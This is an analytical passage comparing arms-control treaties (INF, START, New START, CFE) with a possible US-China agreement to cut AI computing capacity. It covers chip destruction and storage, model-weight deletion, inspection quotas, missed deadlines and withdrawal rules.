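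Exposure matters more when both sides have to cut at the same time. If each starts with ten units and has to remove five, the one that finishes first may have half as many as the other. The parties can reduce this risk by cutting in small matching batches. If each removes half a unit and waits for confirmation before the next batch, neither can fall more than half a unit behind a partner that stops. But small batches need frequent inspections and would slow the reduction.

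The INF parties could also eliminate one class of missile because each still had thousands of strategic warheads, so a few hidden missiles would not have left either of them defenceless. A country that had given up most of its compute would have no such reserve. The deeper the cut, the more a hidden cluster would matter. *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and different intuitions within the team about how large such a cluster could be. This is a reason to make the later steps depend on what inspectors have found as well as the calendar.

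Other countries limit how far the two largest powers could cut by themselves. MIRI estimates that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. If the United States came down to China's level, each would have 10 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's import data, while the rest of the world would have about 18 per cent. American companies own a good deal of the capacity in other countries, so Washington could include some of it in its own cuts, but the rest would need its own limits before the two powers cut much further.

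## What counts as eliminated

A missile in a warehouse can go back into service, so the treaties generally counted a weapon until its owner had finished an agreed procedure for destroying or altering it. New START relaxed this rule for its limits on deployed weapons, but its limit of 800 launchers and bombers also included non-deployed ones.

The rule sometimes counted missiles that a submarine no longer carried. Under START, a submarine's launch tubes stopped counting only when the owner cut out the whole missile section. The United States did not do this when it refitted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles instead of ballistic missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service, each submarine therefore still counted as 24 missiles with 8 warheads apiece, for a total of 768 warheads across the four.

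An AI agreement would need a similar rule on what counts as eliminated, because an owner can plug an unplugged chip back in. The treaties' procedures ranged from burning a missile to removing the hatch from a launch tube, and the cheaper ones were usually easier to undo.

### Burning, cutting and crushing missiles

The INF Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* was meant to let each side establish exactly what the other was destroying and to make restoration impossible. Just before elimination began, an inspector from the other side recorded the type and number of the items and could look inside the launch canisters.

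The method of elimination depended on the missile. Crews burned or blew up the stages of solid-fuel missiles such as the Pershing II and the SS-20, then crushed or burned what was left. They cut the airframes of cruise missiles in half lengthwise and severed the wings and tail. Most cuts had to avoid the assembly joints, because a crew could have bolted parts separated there back together. An inspector checked that each stage carried no instruments, then watched it continuously as it burned, so the owner could not use the fire as an engine test.

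When the work was done, a representative of the owner and the leader of the inspection team signed a record of it. The missile was no longer counted once the owner had also sent formal notice.

The protocol left some useful hardware intact. Crews cut the chassis of a Pershing II launcher in two, but an SS-20 launcher lost only its missile equipment, its supports and at least 78 centimetres of chassis behind the rear axle, and was still a heavy truck afterward. START later required the same cut on mobile launchers, and the Congressional Research Service explains that it made the chassis too short to support a missile.

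Article X of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty also let each side destroy up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them during the first six months. The launches had to be at least six hours apart, and every stage had to ignite. The owner could not use the missile as a target for an interceptor or collect flight data, except unencrypted data needed for safety. These conditions made it hard to use the launches as final weapons tests.

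The INF Treaty did not require either side to destroy the warheads. Before a missile reached the elimination site, its owner could remove the nuclear device and the guidance system and keep both. Neither side therefore had to show the other its warhead designs, although the protocol does not give that as the reason.

Some warheads outlasted their missiles by decades. The W84 armed the American ground-launched cruise missile, and the United States had eliminated the last of those missiles by 1991. Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026), a Russian version of an annual survey by Hans Kristensen and colleagues, reports that the United States took about 15 years to dismantle its roughly 400 W84s and finished only recently.

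### Tanks into bulldozers

The CFE states had many more items to destroy and could choose among several methods. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction*, the aim for tanks was to remove their firepower, mobility and armour protection. A state could cut a tank up, blow it up, smash it with a heavy ball, or crush it until the hull and turret were each at least a fifth narrower. A state that chose cutting had to take off the turret, sever the gun barrel close to the breech and cut out the parts of the hull that held the final drives, which turn the tracks.

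Negotiators also tried to anticipate cheating. A state had to destroy a gun's breech as well as its barrel, because some guns could otherwise have been fitted with a spare barrel. Each item had to arrive at the reduction site with all its specified parts assembled. Otherwise a state could have collected pieces of derelict tanks and claimed credit for destroying working ones.

The CFE Treaty let states convert some vehicles instead of destroying them. Conversion means altering an item so that it no longer counts, or counts as something else. The Soviet Union was the main supporter of this option. Each state could turn a limited number of tanks and armoured combat vehicles into bulldozers, cranes, fire engines and other civilian machines. For most large armies, the quota for armoured combat vehicles was 15 per cent of the state's ceiling, up to 3,000.

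The state first had to disable the gun and cut away part of the armour. The vehicle then stopped counting against the treaty's limits, even if it had not yet been converted into a bulldozer. Moscow had argued for this because it doubted it could finish the conversions within 40 months. In return, the state had to keep reporting the vehicle until the work was complete, and to destroy it if it was never converted.

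The cost of destruction affected how states met their obligations. Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, reports that Germany, which had inherited East Germany's arsenal, spent an estimated 100 million Deutschmarks or more on its reductions. Germany met a substantial part of its liability by selling or giving equipment to NATO allies. The recipients had their own ceilings, so NATO's permitted total did not rise, but the transferred equipment still worked.

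Other states exported their surplus, a practice that Wallner considers consistent with the treaty but morally questionable. Belarus stopped its reductions in February 1995, saying it would rather sell its tanks than pay to destroy them. It resumed in October after Germany promised help. Russia objected to the cost of destroying the equipment it had moved beyond the Urals. In 1996 the other parties agreed that, under certain conditions, Russia could leave the vehicles outdoors with their hoods raised until they decayed.

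An AI drawdown could have the same problem with transfers. If a government could meet its ceiling by letting companies sell surplus chips to a data centre in a third country, those companies might rent the capacity back the next day. The CFE Treaty's national ceilings prevented this only for transfers between its parties.

### Fewer warheads on the same missile

START let the parties reduce their attributed warheads without giving up missiles by downloading, which meant lowering the number of warheads attributed to each missile of a given type. Article III, in the text published by the US State Department, limited each side to 1,250 downloaded warheads at any one time and allowed downloading only for missile types that existed at signing. The United States could download the Minuteman III and two other types, and those two could account for no more than 500 of the 1,250.

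Downloading is easy to reverse if the owner only removes warheads, because stored warheads can fill the empty places on the platform at the front of the missile. The United States therefore had to destroy the old platform and fit a new one on every downloaded Minuteman III. The same rule applied to any other missile type whose attributed number of warheads fell by more than two. For example, a type reduced from eight warheads to six could keep its platforms, but a reduction to five required new ones.

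A party could not station missiles of the same type with different numbers of attributed warheads at one ICBM base. Inspectors therefore knew how many warheads to expect on any missile of that type at the base. If a party downloaded a type of ICBM other than the Minuteman III to four warheads, it also could not attribute more than four to any new type of ICBM.

### The dispute over New START conversions

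New START made elimination much cheaper. Under START, the owner of a missile silo had to dig it out to a depth of eight metres or blow it up to a depth of six. Under New START, the owner could fill it with gravel or devise another method. The other side might be entitled to a demonstration of that method but could not reject it.

The United States used this freedom on its submarines, disabling four of the 24 launch tubes on each and continuing to carry missiles in the other 20. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* lists 14 such submarines, for a total of 56 disabled tubes. The United States also converted 41 B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons, according to the Nautilus Institute's *After New START*. Thirty are in active service, ten are in storage and one crashed.

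When New START's limits took effect in February 2018, Russia complained that it could not confirm that the US changes were permanent. The United States insisted that its procedures were sufficient. The two governments extended the treaty in 2021 without settling the matter, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Russia had no formal means of forcing the United States to change its procedures.

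Later evidence supports Russia's complaint about the bombers. The US Air Force said restoring nuclear weapons to some B-52s would cost $4.5 million (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*), or $150,000 a bomber if that sum covers the 30 in active service. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* describes the work as limited changes to wiring, connection boxes and the switches for nuclear codes. Although the work is cheap, it may not be quick, since American law allows until the end of 2029 to complete any reconversion.

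The submarine launch tubes are a harder case. They could hold 56 Trident missiles with up to 448 warheads, but The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* says it is unclear how much work reactivating them would take. Five days after New START expired, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the Navy had begun to load more missiles onto some submarines. The report calls these missiles ICBMs, which submarines do not carry, so it is weak evidence of what the Navy had done.

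The Air Force also said it was ready to put more warheads on its Minuteman III missiles if ordered, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Il Giornale expects this to be more complicated than restoring the bombers because some missiles would need new platforms, the same obstacle that START's platform rule relied on.

An easily reversed cut still has advantages. If New START had kept the old procedures, the United States would have had to cut up whole submarines to remove a few tubes from each, and it might have refused. A party that can restore its forces also has some protection if the other side cheats. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States keeps about 1,930 of the roughly 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile in storage as a hedge against such surprises.

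### Four ways to take AI chips out of use

The parties to an AI drawdown could destroy chips, move them to monitored sites, restrict them to inference or store them switched off. The ratings below are estimates based partly on how comparable treaty procedures worked.

| Option | Ease of checking | Speed of reversal | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the chips | High: inspectors count them and watch | Slow if chip production has stopped; otherwise months | The full value of the chips and of their future work |
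| Move them to monitored sites | High for the number of chips, low for what they compute | Days, if the host expels the inspectors | Moving costs and some lost working time |
| Restrict them to inference | Medium: inspectors must check connections or software | Days to weeks | The value of training; most services continue |
| Store them switched off | High: seals, cameras and no power supply | Weeks, to reinstall and test them | All their work while in storage, plus loss of resale value |

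Destruction is the simplest form of elimination to check, although inspectors would need a version of the CFE rule on complete assemblies, because an owner could try to claim credit for chips that had already failed in service. Inspectors could test a random sample and compare serial numbers with the inventory before the chips were shredded.

The procedure would accomplish little if chip factories kept running. Epoch AI has found that quarterly chip sales are growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If both countries destroyed half their chips while the industry kept producing enough to expand the original stock at that same rate, new chips would replace the lost capacity in a little over five months.

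Chips at monitored sites can keep doing useful work, but inspectors would have to check what that work was. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which the data centre records what each chip did, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. The owner then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors would have little margin for error. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per run. A run of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed. A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of them to rule out one such run. Scher and Thiergart call shared, trusted computers "a tall order".

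Restricting chips to inference is the closest equivalent of the New START conversions. Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the external connections of each group of chips to keep the chips out of large training runs. Like a converted bomber, each group would keep most of its original hardware, and its owner could restore the fast connections once inspectors had left.

A more durable restriction would correspond to START's new platforms. Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor that controls which other chips a chip can communicate with. It sits beside the chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think one version could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips. An agreement should also let the other side reject a method of restriction before it takes effect. Under the CFE Treaty, a new reduction procedure counted only after the parties'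 joint group had approved it.

Storing chips is almost as easy to check as destroying them, and the owner keeps the chips. They lose value quickly, though, because a chip stored for three years in a guarded warehouse is a generation or two behind. Stored chips would also give both sides a reserve, like America's stored warheads. Either side could bring its chips back into use, whether to respond to cheating or to break the agreement first.

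The parties could limit this danger by counting stored chips separately instead of treating them as eliminated. An AI agreement could, like New START, set one limit for working chips and a higher one for all chips. It could then lower both. A chip would stop counting toward the higher limit only after inspectors had watched it being destroyed.

### The proposal to destroy a fraction of the chips

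A participant in an online discussion of AI risk proposed that the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips when AI reaches an agreed level of capability. This addresses the common objection that nobody could verify a deal to slow AI, because inspectors can easily confirm that a chip has been destroyed, whereas they would find it hard to prove that a working chip is not helping to build a stronger model.

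The proposer accepts that a well-run comprehensive agreement would probably be better, because it would leave the chips available for safety research and ordinary business. Destroying chips is meant as an option for governments that cannot agree on how to monitor such uses, or have no time to develop the technology to do so.

Even this simple deal requires each side to know roughly how many chips the other has. The proposer expects intelligence agencies to estimate the number to within 5 per cent, because neither country is likely to start hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records will exist. Another participant was less confident, noting that public estimates by SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg of Huawei's chip production in 2025 differ by 50 per cent. China and the United States might also distrust production records written by each other's chipmakers. Undeclared chips would matter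 most in a deep cut, so the proposal is safer for a first reduction of perhaps a quarter than for one of 90 per cent.

One reader called START and New START a bad analogy for reducing AI. Warheads beyond what a country needs for deterrence do nothing for its economy, apart from any highly enriched uranium that can be diluted into reactor fuel. Even an old AI chip can do useful civilian work, so destroying it is a permanent loss. The reply was that this difference is important but doesn't make the comparison useless, especially for people who have never heard of the treaties.

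The reply is right about the procedures, since inspectors can count and destroy an object whether or not it has civilian value. The objection is much stronger as a reason why governments might refuse, because they would be writing off hardware worth tens of billions of dollars.

The INF Treaty let the Soviet Union keep the trucks that had carried its SS-20s, and the CFE Treaty let states turn tanks into bulldozers. In both cases a crew could cut away the dangerous part and leave the rest. A chip has no separate dangerous part to remove, because the same circuits that train a dangerous model also analyse medical scans. The parties can preserve a chip's civilian value only by leaving it able to compute, and then they have to monitor it.

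### Deleting model weights

To withdraw a particular model for good, the parties would have to delete its weights. An inspector could watch an engineer erase a file and confirm that the disk was blank, much as an inspector could watch a missile burn, but would have no way of knowing whether the file was the last copy.

A leading model's weights may take up about a terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. A developer normally has several copies, on the machines that serve customers and in backups, and an employee or a thief may have made others. A search of every data centre would miss a copy on a card kept somewhere else.

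INF inspectors could not rule out hidden missiles either, but a hidden missile is much less useful than a hidden file. The missile needs a launcher and a trained crew, and the treaty banned the flight tests that would have shown whether it still worked. A file needs no crew and doesn't wear out, and its owner can test it in private.

Deletion would be more credible if the weights had never left a guarded site. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that centre closely. For a new model, inspectors could start monitoring before training and follow every copy until its deletion. They could not reconstruct such a history for a model already in service, and deleting the developer's copies would not recall weights it had already published. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and rewards for whistleblowers to work well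 for checking many kinds of claims. These methods might reveal some hidden copies, but they could not prove that none remained.

Even complete deletion would leave the people who trained the model and the methods they had published. Those people could train a replacement, probably for less than the original. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a developer that needed 90 days to train a model could, two years later, train an equally capable one in ten days on the same chips.

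Knowledge of how to build missiles survived the INF Treaty too. Both countries kept their missile engineers, and the Soviet factory at Votkinsk continued to assemble a longer-range missile with a stage that looked like one from a banned type. In its 2020 budget request, the US Defense Department asked for nearly $100 million to develop three missiles that would exceed the INF limits, according to the Arms Control Association. The last eliminations had taken place almost three decades earlier.

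Eliminating missiles was useful even though the knowledge and warheads survived, because a state had to build new missiles before it could use the warheads, and that takes factories, money and visible tests. Chips would have to be the equivalent of missiles in an AI drawdown, since stored weights and trained researchers can do little without them. But 16 H100s are enough to run a one-terabyte model, so the parties would have to control groups of chips that small to make hidden weights as useless as a warhead without a missile.

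## Inspections, missed deadlines and exit

Inspectors can confirm that a missile is gone by watching it burn, but to know whether the other side is keeping to a schedule, they also have to return to count what remains. The INF and CFE treaties set yearly quotas for these visits and changed them as the reductions went on. The parties made nearly all the cuts on time. The worst breaches came years later, when the parties only had to stay within the limits they had reached.

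### Inspection quotas

After the baseline inspections, Article XI of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* allowed each party 20 inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185 over 13 years. The missiles had to be eliminated within the first three years, so two-thirds of the quota was for the following decade, when inspectors could return to former bases and check that no missiles had come back. Inspectors also observed the eliminations, and those visits did not count towards the quota.

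The Soviet factory at Votkinsk needed closer attention because it still assembled a permitted missile with a stage that looked like part of the banned SS-20. The INF Treaty let the United States monitor the factory's gates continuously for up to 13 years. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes thirty American inspectors who lived beside the factory and watched every truck that left. The United States assembled no comparable missile, so Soviet inspectors watched a former missile plant at Magna, Utah.

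Both sides also relied on satellites, and the treaty prohibited them from interfering with each other's. Up to six times a year, each side could ask the other to open the shelter roofs at a base for longer-range mobile missiles. The other side then had six hours to move the missiles and launchers into the open, where a satellite could photograph them.

The CFE states based their quotas on military units and sites, such as regiments, air wings and storage depots. The table uses the percentages in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification* and adds a hypothetical state with 200 such units.

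| Period | Share of units open to inspection | State with 200 units |
|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 40 inspections |
| Each of the three years of reductions | 10% | 20 a year |
| 120 days after the reductions | 20% | 40 inspections |
| Every later year | 15% | 30 a year |

Inspection quotas were highest just before and just after the cuts, when a full count mattered most. During the cuts, inspectors could also attend any destruction or conversion, and the host could not refuse.

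States could use part of the quota for challenge inspections of places that the other side had not declared. The host could refuse if it gave reasonable assurance that the place contained no treaty-limited equipment. Naval infantry and internal security forces were open only to challenge inspections. This left a gap in verification because Moscow had reassigned tanks to its naval infantry before the treaty entered into force.

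Wallner counts 2,351 CFE inspections up to the end of the reduction period. On average, the Eastern states received more than twice as many inspections as they carried out, and Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova carried out none. NATO's members planned their inspections together and pooled the results. They later opened their database to the Eastern states and took 165 Eastern inspectors along as guests. A right to inspect is of little use to a government that cannot afford inspectors, which would matter in an AI agreement with many small parties.

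### Meeting the deadlines

Both INF parties finished their reductions on time in mid-1991. The Soviet Union dissolved within five months of signing START, and the treaty did not enter into force for another three years. The governments began cutting anyway. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* (1996), the United States had 10,563 strategic warheads in 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271. According to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001), the American and former Soviet totals had fallen to 8,824 and 9,568 by the time START entered into force in December 1994. The United States was therefore already below the first interim ceiling of 9,150, which it had three years to meet.

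The cuts continued through 1996 despite a hard-fought Russian election and President Boris Yeltsin's illness. At the deadline in December 2001, the United States had 5,949 attributed warheads, only 51 below the limit, and the former Soviet states had about 5,520. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their warheads to Russia by 1996, and the United States helped them destroy the missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia announced that it had met its obligations, though it still had questions about how some other provisions had worked (Acronym Institute).

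Both governments might have made the early cuts without START, which did not bind them until December 1994. But they had known its ceilings since 1991, so planners may have started early to meet them.

START II, which the US and Russian presidents signed in January 1993, would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads. The US Senate took three years to approve it. The Russian parliament took longer, partly because it worried about American missile defences, and the treaty never took effect. Its deadlines never began to run, so neither side missed one, and the good record of the other treaties therefore leaves out this failure.

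New START's parties met their limits in February 2018. The CFE Treaty is the only one of the four whose parties missed a deadline. The CFE states were ahead of schedule at the end of the second phase, having made more than 70 per cent of the cuts when 60 per cent was required. By Wallner's count, they had removed 47,424 items, or 95 per cent of the required total, by the final deadline in November 1995. Other accounts give a figure of more than 50,000 items. Armenia was slightly over its limits, and Azerbaijan and Belarus were further over theirs.

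Some states also lowered their declared liabilities by listing equipment as awaiting export. Russia listed several hundred items as due to leave the treaty area, a category the treaty did not contain.

Russia fell much further behind on the Soviet pledge to eliminate equipment located east of the Urals. It had eliminated only about a third by the deadline at the end of 1995, and the other parties extended the deadline to 2000. They also agreed to consider a substitute if Russia ran out of money. The pledge was not part of the treaty, so Russia did not breach the treaty by missing the deadline.

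### The flank dispute

Russia breached the treaty itself in the flank zones, northern and southern areas with extra limits to prevent a new build-up. The southern zone included the Russian side of the Caucasus. Russia's flank zones covered more than half of its European territory, but it could keep only 20 per cent of its treaty-limited equipment there. It could station six times as many tanks in the small region of Kaliningrad as there. The negotiators had drawn the zones in 1990, before the Soviet Union broke up, and when war broke out in Chechnya, Moscow wanted more armour in the south than the limits allowed.

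Russia proposed a temporary exclusion zone in February 1995, and NATO rejected it. NATO then offered to take some regions out of the flank zones, Russia asked for different ones, and Turkey objected to a compromise that would have freed more Russian forces near its border. Russia exceeded the limits when they took effect on 17 November. Wallner also found that Russia had understated its flank holdings by almost half.

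The matter went to the Joint Consultative Group, where all the parties were represented and decisions required consensus. The parties agreed on principles for a smaller flank zone and, in the meantime, called Russia's position a "technical violation". At a review conference in May 1996, they redrew the zone's boundaries and gave Russia three more years to reach its new limits. Russia could keep 1,897 tanks in the remaining zone during that time and 1,800 afterwards. In return, it accepted up to ten extra inspections a year in the areas removed from the zone and agreed to report its flank holdings every six months.

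The group handled lateness by allowing Russia more time and more equipment in exchange for more inspection. This kept Russia, the largest party, in the treaty for another decade and gave the other states better information than they had before, though it arguably rewarded Russia for being late. NATO also avoided a formal amendment, which would have needed ratification.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

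The INF Treaty worked for years after the last missile due for elimination was destroyed. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how the treaty later broke down over one type of cruise missile, which Russia calls the 9M729.

The INF Treaty allowed a party to test a cruise missile meant for ships or aircraft by launching it from a fixed test stand on land. According to Daniel Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, Russia fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from such a stand, and also fired it from a mobile launcher, but to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia said the missile's longest flight covered less than 480 kilometres.

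Coats said the secret development probably began in the mid-2000s. The right to inspect had lapsed in 2001, but inspectors might have missed the violation anyway, because nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it. American intelligence noticed suspicious activity by 2008. The US government raised it with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014.

The treaty's Special Verification Commission, which handled such disputes, took up this one in November 2016 and again in December 2017 without progress. In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display the missile if the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States rejected the offer and demanded that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. On 2 February the United States suspended its obligations and gave the required six months' notice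 of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations in response, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

### Suspensions, withdrawal and expiry

The CFE Treaty required 150 days' notice of withdrawal. In 2007 Russia suspended its participation instead, after NATO members refused to ratify an updated version of the treaty until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova. Russia formally remained a party for the next 16 years but did not accept inspections. It withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO states responded by suspending the treaty. *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet, 2025) credits the treaty with more than 5,500 inspections and the elimination of more than 72,000 items over 20 years.

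New START's inspections ended before its limits did. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year (Axios, *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty*, 2023). Both governments stopped them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia barred them, citing difficulties in getting its own inspectors to American sites (Arms Control Association, *Russia Suspends New START*). The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year but last met in October 2021 (Defense News, *US accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms control treaty*, 2023). Russia called off a session planned for November 2022 and later linked its refusal to reschedule to American policy on Ukraine.

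Russia suspended New START in February 2023. It stopped exchanging data and allowing inspections but promised to stay within the treaty's limits and keep announcing missile launches, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and announced countermeasures that June.

American intelligence could still estimate Russian numbers, but with less confidence. The State Department could not say whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit in 2022. Lawfare reports that the department judged that Russia "likely did not exceed" the limit in 2023.

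As New START's end approached, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year. Trump called the proposal a "good idea" but did not take it up, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would observe the old limits as long as the United States did. Negotiators also discussed an informal six-month understanding.

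US Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted any new agreement to include China, whose stockpile he put at more than 600 warheads, up from the low 200s in 2020 (RFE/RL). China has long said that the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 warheads each, must cut their arsenals substantially before it accepts limits (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*).

The three presidents discussed nuclear weapons in an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. By December no negotiations on a new treaty had begun.

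### Failures during and after the cuts

| Treaty | Deadline | Result at the deadline | First major breakdown afterwards | Time after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | June 1991 | Met | Secret missile development, probably mid-2000s | About 14 years |
| START | December 2001 | Met | None before it expired in 2009 | – |
| New START | February 2018 | Met | Russia bars inspections, August 2022 | 4½ years |
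| CFE | November 1995 | 95% of cuts made; some limits missed | Russia suspends participation, 2007 | 12 years |

The reduction schedules worked well, even when governments fell and money ran short. Keeping the agreements in force afterwards was harder. While a state is making reductions, it has a clear task with a deadline and can watch its rival do the same. Ten years later, the benefits are less visible, new leaders have new grievances, and the weapons that worry them most may be ones the treaty does not cover.

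The earlier cuts outlasted the treaties' later failures. The SS-20s stayed destroyed, and Russia had to develop a new missile to break the INF Treaty. An AI drawdown could not count on such a long quiet period, because the parties would have to keep lowering the ceiling as algorithms improved. It would therefore need new concessions at the stage when arms treaties have tended to fail.

### Phases that wait for inspectors

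None of the four treaties made a later phase depend on inspectors confirming the earlier one. The dates were fixed, so a party that doubted its rival's compliance had to keep cutting or break the treaty. Negotiators of an AI treaty could write a conditional schedule, in which each phase begins only after inspectors have verified the previous one. Neither country would then have to make deep cuts while it still doubted that the other had made the first, shallow ones.

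The CFE quotas give a rough idea of how much inspection it would take to catch false declarations. Suppose a country declares 200 data centres and has understated the number of chips at ten of them. If inspectors visit 40 sites at random, the CFE rate for the periods just before and just after the cuts, they have a 90 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the ten. With 20 visits, the rate for a year of reductions, the chance is 66 per cent. Both figures assume that inspectors recognise every false declaration at the sites they visit. Visits to declared sites would not find data centres that the country left off its list.

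A conditional schedule lets either side stop the reductions by refusing to accept that the other has complied. Russia never accepted that American conversions under New START were permanent, so a further phase that depended on its agreement would not have begun. Delays in good faith could also stall the reductions. The CFE states made 95 per cent of their cuts, and a rule requiring 100 per cent would have let Belarus hold up the other 29 parties.

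A better rule might be for the next phase to start automatically on its scheduled date unless inspectors report a shortfall above an agreed size, perhaps 5 per cent. Such a report would delay the next cut, but the existing ceiling and the ban on new chips would stay in force, so a party that invented objections could not use the delay to expand. The parties would also need to keep the checks short, since the CFE Treaty's 120-day verification period is about as long as AI systems currently take to double the length of the tasks they can complete.

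### Inspections and trade secrets

Companies would object to foreign inspectors in their data centres, where they keep model weights and customers' data. The INF parties had similar worries about their missile factories. Gate monitoring partly addressed these worries, because inspectors checked what left the factory without watching the work inside. At a data centre, inspectors would record every chip that entered or left and measure the site's electricity use, without needing to see the weights.

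This method suits a limit on the number of chips. It would not show what the chips were computing, so to verify a limit on training, inspectors would need more access, such as the sampled records and trusted computers that Scher and Thiergart describe. Each additional kind of access protects the treaty better but puts the company's secrets at greater risk. The parties might reduce this conflict by starting with chip numbers and adding checks on how the chips are used in later phases, once engineers on both sides had tested the equipment.

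Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous remote monitoring as the main method, with visits to the largest sites and any others where something looks wrong. They studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, while treaties with many members used an international body in almost half. International bodies used remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. An agreement between only the United States and China would probably begin with mutual inspection, the arrangement companies would like least.

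Under the same proposal, unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. Governments have often been reluctant to accuse a state that has a powerful protector, and with an automatic trigger they would not have to decide whether to do so. The trigger would need careful calibration, or ordinary surges in commercial computing would set it off.

An AI inspectorate could also have trouble hiring staff, because it would compete for the same people as the companies it inspects. International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors who later joined a competitor of a company they had inspected could share what they had seen, so the parties might need to restrict where former inspectors could work.

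### Six months' notice

The INF Treaty's six-month notice period was meant to give the other side time to change course or prepare. That is short compared with the years it takes to develop a missile, but long in AI. In 2026 both the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated that AI time horizons were doubling about every four months. At that pace, time horizons would grow 2.8-fold (2^(6/4)) during the INF Treaty's notice period, 2.3-fold during the CFE Treaty's 150-day notice period, and more than ninefold in the 13 months between the two INF commission meetings on the 9M729.

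These multiples describe AI development without any agreement, and a drawdown would presumably have slowed it. A state that had destroyed most of its chips could not return to the old pace within six months, but one that had only sealed its chips in a warehouse could start reinstalling them in weeks. It might then advance faster than before by using methods other countries had discovered in the meantime.

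The INF Treaty had a six-month notice period for withdrawal, but it protected neither side because both suspended their obligations on the first day. Russia's suspensions of the CFE Treaty and New START were not formal withdrawals. An AI agreement would therefore need rules for suspension. These could require inspectors to stay and chips to remain sealed until the notice period ended. If a state expelled the inspectors earlier, the others could treat that as an immediate exit and respond at once.

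A long notice period also binds the victim of a violation. If one country found another's secret training cluster, it would not want to wait six months before restarting its own chips. Negotiators could set a long period for ordinary withdrawal and a much shorter one for cases where a serious breach has been found, but they would have to decide who makes that finding. A body that works by consensus, like the CFE states' group, could not make it if the accused country objected.

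### Whether AI limits can be verified

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker made an early case that inspectors could verify limits on AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. He concluded that the difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed, provided governments developed ways to check chips without exposing secrets and set up a partial system early that they could expand quickly. The study predates reasoning models, which made inference, and therefore small clusters, much more important.

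MIRI's 2025 draft treaty relies on tracking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found this workable for most chips but could not rule out large hidden sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues are optimistic about the design of an inspectorate, but they set aside whether the United States and China would agree to one.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, answer no to both the technical and the political question. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, published their article in July. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They also argue that China is behind in hardware and leading models, so slowing everybody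 else down would help it catch up. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor compliance record.

On the technical side, the article calls meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime". The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. According to a note at the end, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, from a conversation with one of the two writers.

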